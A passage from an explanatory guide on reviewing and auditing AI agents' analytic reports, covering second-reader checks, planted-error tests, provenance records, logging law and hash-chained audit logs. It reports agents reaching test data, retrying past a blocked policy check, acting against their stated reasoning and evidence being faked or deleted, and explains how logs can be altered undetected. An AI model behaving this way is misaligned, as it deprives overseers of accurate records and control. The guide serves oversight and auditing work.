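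An agent's check of its own work can't replace a second reader. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working on command-line tasks detected an average of 61% of their own errors and repaired only about half of those. A page reference from an AI reader doesn't prove that it checked the entry, either. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped two columns in a table of extracted data, and the model checking the table confirmed the misplaced entries and cited page numbers for them.

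A second reader raises fewer false alarms when it can see what the agent did. Zhang and colleagues compared an evaluator that read the full record of queries and results with one that read mainly the answer. The evaluator with the full record caught 30 of the 33 faulty cases and the other caught 29, but the first raised 4 false alarms on the 39 sound cases and the second raised 19. In the stability tests, evaluators with the full record gave the same verdict in all five runs for only 82% of cases on average, so Zhang and colleagues advise against letting such an evaluator block or approve releases by itself.

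An agent's account of how carefully it worked can make a reviewer worse at checking its work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models audited restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, but the assistant's account of its work ranged from nothing to a long walkthrough in which it claimed to have verified every requirement.

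All five models caught nearly every error however long the account was, but three rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer. In the worst case, qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Its confidence was just as high when it was wrong. The two Claude models changed much less.

Many of the wrong rejections happened because the auditing model couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut qwen3-next-80b's false rejections from 96% to 65% with the longest account. For an analytic report, the equivalent is to label every query and row count with the claim it supports, and to leave the agent's account of its own checking out of the second reader's input. A review exposing each error was always shown, so Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a confident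 account can hide an error that is harder to find.

People can also use a second system to question the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with separate "audit agents" that can trace a claim, explain why the agent ran an analysis or reproduce a result. Scientists who worked with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed by hand. An audit agent also revealed that the research agent had gained access to test data while building a model. The researchers were testing their own system, and the comparison doesn't show what share of the errors the scientists found.

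A person who catches 60% of errors and a model that catches 71% would together catch 88% if they missed errors independently. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for both. A reviewer who starts with the model's list may also not look beyond it. *Trusting the Tool* explains that automation bias includes missing problems that a tool failed to flag. Calder should therefore finish her own six steps before she opens the list.

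### Measuring a gate with planted errors

The only way to know what a gate catches is to send known errors through it. A test could run as follows:

1. Take reports that someone has verified thoroughly and plant one error in some of them. Base the errors on real faults and include omissions. Rebuild the evidence packet around each error, or the mismatch will give it away.
2. Mix the altered reports with correct ones in the normal queue, a few a week. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when.
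3. Set the gate to hold every test report whatever the reviewer decides, so that no planted figure reaches the board.
4. Count a catch only when the reviewer identifies the planted error. Rejecting the report for some other reason doesn't count.
5. Record how often reviewers reject correct reports, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, a rate of 70%. Forty is a small sample, so the result needs an interval. A standard choice is the Wilson interval, which for a rate *r* in *n* trials runs between

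(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 0.7 and *n* = 40, it runs from about 55% to 82%. Even 55% is far above the 15% at which reviewing the £20,000 reports breaks even, but the £4,000 outputs break even at 75%, so for them the test settles nothing. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 320 planted errors. A single reviewer who catches seven out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, which makes small tests useless for ranking individuals.

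The 70% is also likely to be too high, because people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to see. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the AI systems found them too easily. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors overall, 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. At those rates, a test with three-quarters large errors and one-quarter small ones would give about 49%, while the opposite mix would give about 36%. An organisation should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error.

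Real errors have usually survived the agent's own checks and the automated ones in the packet, so the obvious mistakes are gone before a reviewer sees the report. Planted errors don't go through those checks and can be more obvious. Reviewers may also look harder if test reports arrive often, because they come to expect errors. Real errors also include types that nobody has thought to plant. A test can instead understate how many real errors reviewers catch if they treat it as a formality, as some of Anthropic's paid testers may have done.

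The approval rate is easier to collect but can't replace the test, because a careful reviewer of a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users click without reading, but the stronger evidence is that testers approved 86% of the commands that Anthropic knew to be dangerous.

### Loss of skill and changes to the work

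Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry about reviewers losing their skills back to Lisanne Bainbridge. In 1983 she described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that analysts lose the ability to spot a bad join.

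An organisation can look for such a loss by repeating the planted-error test, but the test will detect only large changes. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 errors in spring and 22 of 40 in autumn, the drop could easily be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers whose pay depends on the tests will probably learn to hunt for planted errors.

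Enforced breaks are a sensible precaution given the decline that Anthropic measured, though neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues tested whether a break restores attention. They didn't test rotating reviewers either, and rotation has a drawback in analytic work because a newcomer doesn't know what the tables should contain. Rotating among people who know the same tables would be safer.

Researchers have tested changes to the reviewer's screen more often. In one randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations were flawed. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. According to the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral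 Nudges*, these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because the trial tested both cues together, we can't tell which one helped. A green light could also mislead reviewers if all three models missed the same error.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a screen that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Participants often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable, so a clearer account of the process can give a reviewer more reasons to approve the answer.

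| Change to the screen | What improved | What did not, or nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about likely mistakes (*MUSE*) | Task success, 90% against 50% without warnings | Few users acted on warnings about interpreting the data |
| Accuracy cue and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | Diagnostic reasoning, by 7.6 points | Separate effect of each cue |
| Requirements and assumptions spelled out (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Speed of finding errors | Accuracy; confidence rose when users missed errors |

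These studies were short, but reviewers do the job for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors could manage the workload of at least five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

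After two months, the researchers introduced six changes. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once in response to the tutors' feedback, but the tutors remained unsure whether their work had any effect. The study measured how the tutors experienced the job, not how many errors they caught. Still, a team can easily show reviewers what their work changed. After Calder rejects the first version of the report, someone can tell her that her comment led the team to repair the month table and recheck the other reports that used it.

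## What the provenance record must contain and how a result is rebuilt from it

Ruth Calder's review kept the 3.75% fall out of the board papers, but the dashboard still had the wrong total. The agent had saved 11,550 to the dashboard's table on Monday morning, before she opened the report, and nobody replaced it. In April an analyst notices that the dashboard and the board's report differ by 1,050 payments. By then the team has repaired the month table, so rerunning the agent's query for the same year gives 12,600 and reveals no fault. The analyst needs the provenance record of the January run to explain the 11,550.

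### Things, activities and responsible parties

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a widely used vocabulary for provenance records. It describes the history of a result with three types of item. An entity is a thing, such as a table, a query or one version of a report. An activity, such as running a query, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. The third type is whoever or whatever bears responsibility. W3C calls this an "agent", but "responsible party" is clearer here because the term also covers people and companies.

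Seven basic relations connect these items:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| An activity used an entity | The query run used the month table |
| An activity generated an entity | The query run generated the total |
| One activity informed another | The model's reply led to the query run |
| One entity derives from another | The percentage derives from the two totals |
| An entity has a responsible party | The report is attributed to the agent |
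| An activity has a responsible party | The review is associated with Calder |
| One party acts for another | The agent acts for the finance manager |

The links run from result back to cause, so a reader can start at a finished figure. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She learns from the record that a firm called Chart Generators Inc combined a government dataset with a separate list of regions and drew the chart from the combined data, and which employee did both steps. The region list has the same role as the month table, so a region missing from it could drop out of the chart in the same way.

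An agent can use a source without deriving its result from it. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. An agent may open ten tables but base its report on only two. Software can log all ten uses automatically, but someone has to establish which tables affected the report.

Each version of a thing can also be a separate entity. "The month table" and "the month table as it stood on 12 January" are different entities, and if the record named only the first, the analyst would go to the repaired table.

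### Adding prompts, replies and tool calls

W3C published PROV long before companies used language models as agents, so it has no specific types for prompts or model settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In its scheme, each model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a model (an entity with a name, provider, temperature and other settings) and generates a reply. Each tool run is another activity, linked to the model call that informed it.

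Some agent frameworks already log prompts and replies, but usually apart from the rest of the workflow. Putting everything in one graph lets a reader follow a number from a database into a model's reply and on into a saved file. For the first version of the late-payments report, the graph would contain these activities:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model call | Manager's question, standing instructions, list of tables, model | Reply containing the query | Agent, for the finance manager |
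| Query run | Query; both tables as of 12 January | 12,000 and 11,550 | Agent, through the database tool |
| Second model call | The two totals and the conversation so far | Text of the report | Agent |
| Saving | Text and totals | Report version 1 and the dashboard total | Harness |
| Review | Report version 1 and its evidence packet | Request for changes | Ruth Calder |

The analyst can trace the dashboard total back through the saving step and the query run to the month table. They can also follow the links forward from the month table to find everything that depends on it, which is useful for withdrawing a figure (covered in a later section).

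Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and Flowcept then stores the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the AI model stores each prompt, reply and setting. The team demonstrated Flowcept on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics model explores the possible settings, the workflow scores them and an agent chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can spoil many layers.

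The demonstration shows that someone can trace a faulty decision back to sensor data and forward to later layers. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it doesn't measure how much the system fails to capture or whether people find errors faster with it. Their first implementation stores only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the scheme can also record the versions of its model and tools.

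### What to store

PROV describes how the parts of a record fit together, but an organisation still has to choose the fields. The questions someone will ask when a figure looks wrong are a useful starting point.

| Question | What to store | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which data did the agent read? | Version and hash of each source, and a saved copy of what the agent read | The analyst opens the repaired table |
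| Which model answered? | Provider, exact model identifier, date and settings | Nobody can tell whether a model update changed the answer |
| What were its instructions? | The whole request at each model call, including standing instructions, retrieved text and tool descriptions | A choice that the instructions required looks like the model's own |
| Which tools did it have? | Versions of tools, code and database software | A rerun may differ because the software changed |
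| What did it do? | Every tool call in order, with full arguments and results | The log has a query but not the tables it joined |
| What went wrong on the way? | Errors, retries, refusals, blocked actions and unknown outcomes | A third attempt looks like a first |
| Who approved it? | Reviewer, time, version and conditions | Nobody can match the approval to a file |
| Who was it working for? | The chain from a person through any other agents to the account used | The trail ends at a shared account |
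| What came out? | Hash of each released file or saved value, with the run's identifier beside it | Nobody can find the run that produced the figure |

A provenance record can easily omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments. A firm that stored only those fields would know that its agent had sent an email but not to whom. For a database tool, the argument that matters is the SQL.

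The provenance record must include refusals and retries, because a log of only successful actions can make an evasion look like ordinary work. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. An auditor can see both actions in the log, but the log omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent retried with different content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got round it.

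The outcome of an action is sometimes unknown, for example when the connection fails after the harness has sent a request. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that records what it is about to do before it sends anything to an outside service. If the software crashes before it can confirm the result, the action keeps the status "unknown". After restarting, it may request a receipt from the service if the service provides them, but it doesn't resend the request on the assumption that nothing happened. If the log allowed only "succeeded" and "failed", someone could repeat a payment that had already gone through.

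Delegation also leaves gaps in the record. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A gives a task to agent B, whose add-on calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's part in it. The same happens inside a company if all its agents query the database through one account, because the database's log then shows the account and not the finance manager.

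### Measuring whether the record is good enough

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions a record must meet for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict from it, and they give two measures for each. Suppose the late-payments run had eight relevant actions: three looks at the tables, a query that failed because of a misspelt column name, a corrected query, two saves and the submission for review. The harness didn't log the failed query. It logged only the tool, the time and the shared account for the corrected query, not the SQL or the result.

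| Dimension | Measures | Late-payments run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; average share of the necessary fields stored for each recorded action | 7 of 8 actions; 93% of fields |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record; total length of the missing ones | 3 of 5 phases; 2 steps missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the earliest time the record can reveal it | 3 of 4 rules; no violation to time |
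| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | 6 of 8 actions; 2.4 links out of 3 |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against changes, from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed; time needed to verify it | None |

The 93% is the average over the seven recorded actions. Six have all four necessary fields (tool, arguments, result and time) and one has only two, so the average is (6 × 1 + 0.5) / 7. The average is high even though the two missing fields, the SQL and its result, are the ones the analyst needs most. An organisation should therefore require certain fields outright instead of relying on an average.

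The phases are exploring, the failed attempt, the retry, saving and submission. If the failed query is missing from the record, a reviewer can't see the failed attempt or recognise the second query as a retry. The record can't show whether a query followed the rule limiting which tables it may read.

That last problem is an instance of a general result that Nian and colleagues prove. If a rule needs a field and every step that could supply it leaves it out, the rule is undecidable from the record, however many other events the record contains. Suppose an organisation forbids people from approving figures they requested. If the gate stores every approver's name but the harness never stores who requested the figures, nobody can use the record to check the rule for any report.

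The proof takes a few lines because the paper counts a rule as decidable only when every field it needs is available. This definition is slightly too strict for violations. If a rule also requires approval before release, and the timestamps show that the report went out first, the report broke the rule regardless of who asked for it. Zhao's later scheme avoids this problem because one proven exception contradicts a claim even when other records are missing. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an email's log entry lacks the identifier that would link it to an approval, and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the surviving records can't show whether the email was properly approved.

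It therefore makes sense to write the rules first, list the fields each one needs, and then design the log. Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can later recover a field that left no trace. They tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text when no logs remain, using a statistical pattern hidden in each agent's wording. With every agent's name removed, the method attributed between 21.5% and 24.5% of the material at agent level, against at most 4.2% for other methods. However, a team has to plant the pattern before the agents run, and the method can't restore a lost query.

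Logging less would save little time. In the researchers' tests, a checkpoint that inspects and records every tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. But all these measurements come from the researchers' own tools. The researchers haven't yet audited a complete working system against all five conditions, and they don't say how high each measure should be.

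### Three ways to rebuild a result

In the simplest method, a person reads the stored requests, replies, tool calls and results in order, without running anything. This shows what happened and who approved it, but it can't confirm that the stored query produces the stored total.

A stronger method is to replay the run. Software takes the model's replies from the record instead of calling the model, and reruns the code they contain on saved copies of the data. If the total comes out the same, the stored steps account for it. The analyst can then make one change, such as adding a missing row, and see how it affects the total.

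The third method is to run the model again with the same request, which may produce a different answer.

| Method | What the organisation must have saved | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Complete requests, replies, tool calls, results and approvals | What happened and in what order |
| Replay stored replies | All of that, plus the data, code and tool versions | Whether the stored steps produce the result, and which input caused an error |
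| Run the model again | All of that, plus access to the same model and settings | How often the agent makes the same choice |

A replay is valid only up to the first difference from the record. If the query now returned 12,600, the stored second reply would still contain a sentence about a 3.75% fall, because the model wrote it in response to 11,550. The software should stop at the mismatch and report it. For any action with an outside effect, such as sending an email, it should use the stored result instead of repeating the action.

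The terms vary between products. LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, has a "replay" function that calls the model again. In Tanishq1030's forum thread *What is the equivalent of a transaction log for agent systems?*, another user quotes LangGraph's documentation as warning that model calls and requests to other services "fire again" and may return different results. A careless replay could charge a credit card twice. To recover from a crash, LangGraph uses a different function, which reads the stored results of completed steps instead of repeating them.

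Running a model again can give a different answer even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most probable next word. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. An agent that compared annual totals in its first analysis might therefore compare monthly averages when it is run again a few months later.

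The model may also have changed or no longer be available. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models through commercial services and archived the exact model identifiers with the raw requests and replies. Others can therefore audit the runs, even though they can't repeat them on a frozen model. Sources change too, as the month table did.

For these reasons, the stored output, not a rerun, is the authoritative record of what the model produced. A framework may not keep the full record in one place. According to the same forum reply to Tanishq1030, LangGraph's saved checkpoints contain the agent's state and human approvals, but not the assembled instructions, model name or temperature. Those are in a separate trace, which may cover only a sample of runs or lose entries under heavy load. The reply advises saving the full request, response and settings for each model call in the organisation's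 own store. This advice comes from one forum answer about one framework, but any team can test its own system by trying to rebuild an old run.

### Finding the dropped month

In April the analyst starts from the 11,550 on the dashboard.

1. The identifier saved beside the total leads to the run of 12 January.
2. The stored query returned 11,550, so nobody mistyped the number or altered it on its way to the dashboard.
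3. The hashes of both tables differ from today's. The payments table has new rows and the month table has had repairs, so a query on the live tables would not test the January result.
4. The analyst opens the saved copies, confirms that their hashes match the record, and runs the stored query on them. It returns 12,000 and 11,550 again.
5. Counting this year's late payments by their own dates, before the join, gives 12,600. The 1,050 that the join dropped all fall in one month, and the saved month table has no row for it.
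6. The analyst adds that row to a copy of the month table and reruns the query. It returns 12,600, so the missing row accounts for the whole difference.

The analyst didn't need a model for any of this. Without the saved month table, they would have had to stop at step 3 with a suspicion they couldn't prove.

The record can also help explain why the agent used the month table. If the standing instructions in the first request tell the agent to group payments by reporting month, whoever wrote them steered it towards that table. Other reports written under the same instructions may then have the same weakness.

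To learn how often this would happen, the analyst can run the model 20 times on the saved request and data. If the model joins the month table in 14 runs, the rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 48% to 85%. If the provider has retired the January model, the same test on its replacement helps predict future reports but can't explain the old one.

A reviewer can trace a result back only as far as the month table unless the team that maintains that table keeps provenance too. In W3C's example, the newspaper, the chart company and the government agency each supply part of the record, and Betty can trace the chart through all of them because they use the same vocabulary.

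### Reading a model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The stored reply is good evidence that the model wrote those words before the tool ran, but weaker evidence of what caused its choice. Souza and colleagues treat the reply as the explanation in one of their sample queries, which retrieves it to find the reasoning behind a decision.

A model produces each word through a very large calculation on the text so far. It produces its written reasoning the same way, and that reasoning is not a record of the calculation. It can include a sensible reason that made little difference, or omit something that mattered a lot. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose the month table "because finance reports by reporting month". That may be right, or the agent may have chosen the table because it came first in the list, and a reviewer can't tell which by reading the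 record.

An experiment might show whether the agent's stated reason explains its choice. The analyst can move the month table to the bottom of the list, keep the rest of the saved request the same, and run each version 20 times. If the choice changes with the order, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

A model can also act against what it has just written. The models that Peng and colleagues tested reported that a check had failed, then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out. An auditor should therefore use the tool calls and their results to establish what happened.

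Asking the agent in April why it used the month table is even less useful, because a new session has no access to January's calculation. It can only read the record, as the analyst can, and write a plausible explanation. The model's reasoning should therefore go into the record under a label such as "stated reason". Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which the label should also indicate.

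### Logging rules and the outsider test

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

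Even that list omits the model's version and instructions. As Zhao observes, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system. A high-risk version of the late-payments agent could probably comply without keeping a copy of the month table.

Providers, like deployers, must keep their logs for at least six months, according to the text on RGPD's *Article 19* page. Under both that text and the law firm activemind.legal's version of Article 26(6), the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other law, especially on data protection, may provide otherwise. None of these duties applies before December 2027. Since each company has to keep only the logs it controls, a deployer whose provider holds the prompts and replies should settle in the contract how long the provider will keep them and how the deployer can retrieve them.

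Six months is too short a time to keep the record behind an annual figure. People will look at this year's total again when next year's report compares it with the new one, so the record should last at least until someone has checked that comparison. A written retention policy is not enough without proof that the logs were kept, which IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists among the things that smaller firms lack.

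Zhao reported in September 2026 that standards bodies were still drafting more detailed guidance on logging. The two documents to watch are ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. An organisation that copies their field lists before they are final should expect to revise its copy.

Financial auditing already has a good test of whether a record is complete. Under the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1215, the files of public company auditors must contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The files must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Auditors must keep them for seven years. Once a file is complete, auditors may not delete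 anything from it, and they must record the date, name and reason for any addition. If work is undocumented, an oral explanation alone isn't persuasive evidence that anyone did it, and an agent's later account of its own work deserves no more weight.

AS 1215 doesn't apply to an internal report on late payments, but an organisation can use the same test. Each quarter, someone picks an old report at random and gives its record to an analyst who didn't work on the report. The analyst has half a day to rebuild the main figure and name the people responsible. Any question the analyst has to ask a colleague points to a missing field.

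### Storage, privacy and erasure

Keeping every input can take far more storage than necessary if the organisation saves a new copy for each run. Suppose 60 outputs a day each use the same 200-megabyte table. Separate copies take 12 gigabytes a day, or 3 terabytes over 250 working days. If the table changes only once a day, the runs can share one daily copy and refer to it by its hash, which takes 50 gigabytes a year. Some databases can reopen a table as it stood at an earlier time, but they often keep that history for only a limited number of days, so this feature can't replace a saved copy.

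Privacy is the harder problem, because some of the customers who pay late may be individuals, and each saved table is another copy of their personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough audit records can conflict with the EU data protection principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but haven't shown which of these methods leave enough information for an audit.

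The organisation can avoid much of the conflict by saving less data to begin with. For example, counting late payments by month requires only a payment reference, a due date and a payment date. The names and addresses can stay in the original system unless the agent read them. If it did, they are part of what influenced the model, and the prompts and replies may contain them too.

Kodathala describes a way to delete the remaining content and still prove that a decision took place. The system, a gateway that allows or refuses agents' tool calls, encrypts the content of each call and stores it separately from the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the gateway deletes the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction. The hashes that link the rows cover the decision and the content's hash but not the encrypted text, so an auditor can still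 check that nobody has altered the history (the next section explains these hash chains).

Anyone who can guess the deleted content can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash. This is impractical for a long report but easy for a short entry such as "customer 4471, late". Adding a random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the organisation deletes the random value along with the content. Backups are another problem, because a copy made before the redaction still contains the encrypted text. Kodathala's gateway encrypts everything under one master key. If each run had its own key, destroying that key would make every copy of the run's content unreadable. The organisation's lawyers would have to decide whether the remaining hashes still count as personal data.

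Once the content has been deleted, the organisation can still prove that Calder asked for changes to version 1 on 12 January, but nobody can rerun the query to rebuild the result. Before deleting the tables, the organisation should therefore save the monthly counts and the number of rows before and after the join, which don't identify any customer. The analyst could still see from these that one of the twelve months is missing.

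## Keeping the record complete and trustworthy

The analyst who traced the 11,550 in April relied on a record that the harness wrote and the agent's own team stored. Anyone with access to that store could have changed the total and its hash together. The harness might also have left out steps that nobody would think to look for. A record can look normal in either case, so an organisation has to test separately for altered entries and missing steps.

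### Linking the entries of a log

Calder's approval used one hash to fix one file. A hash chain protects a whole log by computing each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry, *H* is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

Real hashes such as SHA-256 are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one that joins the digits, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The entries are last year's total, this year's total and the reported fall in hundredths of a per cent. The starting value is 00.

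| Entry | Content | Joined to the previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12000 | 0012000 | 69 |
| 2 | 11550 | 6911550 | 09 |
| 3 | 375 | 09375 | 63 |

Suppose someone hides the missing month by changing entry 2 to 12600. The joined digits are now 6912600, which gives a hash of 89, but the log has 09. If they also change the stored hash to 89, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash should now be 38 and the log has 63. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain. About one change in 97 would happen to produce the same toy hash, but SHA-256 has so many possible values that nobody can find such a change in practice.

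The last entry is weaker because nothing follows it. Someone can change the 375 and compute a new hash, or delete the entry and leave only two, and the chain will still be valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of genome-design agents, gives the general rule that any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself valid, so a shortened log looks like one that was always short. Someone who can write to the whole log can also change entry 2 and recompute the hashes from there on. The resulting chain, with hashes 69, 89 and 38, is as valid as the original.

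A digital signature makes a log harder to rewrite. The log server signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Someone who can edit the log but lacks the secret key therefore can't forge new entries. Whoever holds the key still can, and that may be the team whose agent is under investigation. Signing entries individually also doesn't reveal whether the last few have been deleted.

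An outside checkpoint deals with both problems. At regular intervals, the log server sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone the team doesn't control. If an auditor has recorded "three entries, ending in 63", both the rewritten chain and the shortened one fail the check. Entries made since the last checkpoint remain unprotected, so with hourly checkpoints, someone could still change up to an hour of the log without being detected.

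In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer adds by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. Their recorder also sealed each batch of 100 events with a single hash.

| Tampering | Chain alone | Chain and sealed batches | Chain, batches and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
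| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the final entry, and no layer raised a false alarm. Only the checkpoint exposed two rival histories, because each was a valid chain. The 90% figure applies to tampering that leaves the later hashes unchanged. Someone who recomputed those hashes could change any entry without the chain alone detecting it.

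Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain but recommend this only for disputing organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, so a company checking its own late-payments reports doesn't need a blockchain. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

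### Integrity, completeness and truth

A hash chain protects a log's integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. It can't show that the log has an entry for every event or that the entries are true.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a log that is intact but incomplete. A service that approves agents' tool calls allows a refund of $450, and the agent pays it. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. After the restart, the log's chain of entries still verifies because only the end is missing, but an auditor finds no record of who authorised the refund.

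Shaw reproduced this fault with a database that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in each run, yet all five chains still verified. The remedy is to save each decision before answering, and to refuse the request if saving fails. Shaw tested the service with this order in 70 runs, nearly all with one of 13 kinds of failure. Across 155,946 requests, no decision that reached a client was missing from the log.

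Saving the record first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's log could still record a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop, far more than an analytic agent needs. The larger drawback is that the agent's work stops whenever the log is unavailable. Stopping is reasonable when the agent is emailing a customer, but perhaps excessive when a manager wants a first look at a total.

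Even this log doesn't show which actions took place. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never got an answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor who reads "allowed" as "done" would count actions that never happened, so the log needs to record outcomes separately.

An unaltered record can still be false. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that a compromised system can suppress a real message and record a harmless substitute, in which case a checkpoint proves only that the substitute existed by a certain time. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence of what AI agents had done. An entry can also accurately record a wrong result, such as the 11,550.

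### When only the harness writes the record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of agents' records so far. Its title refers to the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct doesn't prove it. The paper first examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, most of them for programming. In all 16, only the harness writes the record. Three keep an audit log, but an outsider has to trust the harness that wrote it. The other 13 have no audit log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the code behind each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave partial credit to the remaining one.

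The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it only detects changes made after a record is written.

Harnesses also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the released software, this left 19 records incomplete, with 37 of the model's 412 tool calls missing in total.

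The same fault could matter a great deal in analysis. An agent might ask for the annual total and the monthly counts in one reply. If the harness refused both and the agent then asked only for the total, the record would not show that it had also requested the monthly counts, which would have revealed that a month was missing.

SWE-agent's losses are unusual, however. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a record whether it is one of the 33.

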